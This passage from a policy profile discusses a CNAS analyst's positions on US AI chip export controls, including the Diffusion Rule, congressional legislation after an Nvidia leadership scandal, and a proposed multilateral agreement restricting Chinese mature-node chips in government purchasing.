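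Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) argued that the order pointed towards a system where different countries get different versions of the same American model. That would go further than the 2025 country tiers, which did not vary what foreign customers could do with a chatbot. Kilcrease was a source for Babcock's Christian Science Monitor article on the dispute, *Anthropic and Government Face off Again over AI* (2026), but CNAS's notice of the article does not quote her, so the notice does not show her view of controls on models.

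In November she turned to Congress. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned that month amid allegations of an affair with a Chinese spy, and that Congress was considering limits on chip sales by early December. Kilcrease and her CNAS colleague Vivek Chilukuri responded to the resignation with an article, *The Nvidia Scandal Is a Wake-Up Call for Congress*. According to Bangura's *Nvidia announces new national security compliance programs* (2026), Nvidia has since reinstated Huang and is expanding its programmes for complying with export controls.

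Legislation would affect how long the controls last as well as how strict they are. BIS imposed the Diffusion Rule without a vote in Congress, and the next administration abandoned it four months later, also without a vote. Foreign governments and chip companies could rely on a statute for longer, though a mistake in it would also be harder to correct. In her 2024 testimony, Kilcrease had already asked for more involvement from Congress.

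Her proposal with Gertz for an agreement on semiconductors is more specific, but it addresses a different problem, China's growing share of the market for mature-node chips, which are the older, simpler chips found in cars and household appliances. In 2023 she said the United States was badly prepared for this. CNAS (2025) recommended in May 2025 that Washington negotiate an agreement with other countries on semiconductor supply. Kilcrease and Gertz developed the idea in a signed comment for a US trade investigation into excess industrial capacity, and CNAS has also published their *A Sectoral Agreement on Semiconductors*.

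They argue that a manufacturer outside China may need customers in more than one country to compete with Chinese prices, which they regard as distorted by unfair trade practices. Several countries would therefore sign a binding agreement under which each government restricts Chinese mature chips in its own purchasing and keeps that purchasing open to suppliers from every other member. A chipmaker in one member country could then count on government demand in all of them.

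The agreement governs which chips countries buy from China, not which chips they can get from the United States, so it would not replace the Diffusion Rule. It does show how Kilcrease would try to win partners' cooperation. They would accept limits on Chinese chips in return for access to one another's government contracts. Under the Diffusion Rule, a middle-tier government that gave Washington assurances got a higher cap, which only loosened a restriction Washington had just imposed.
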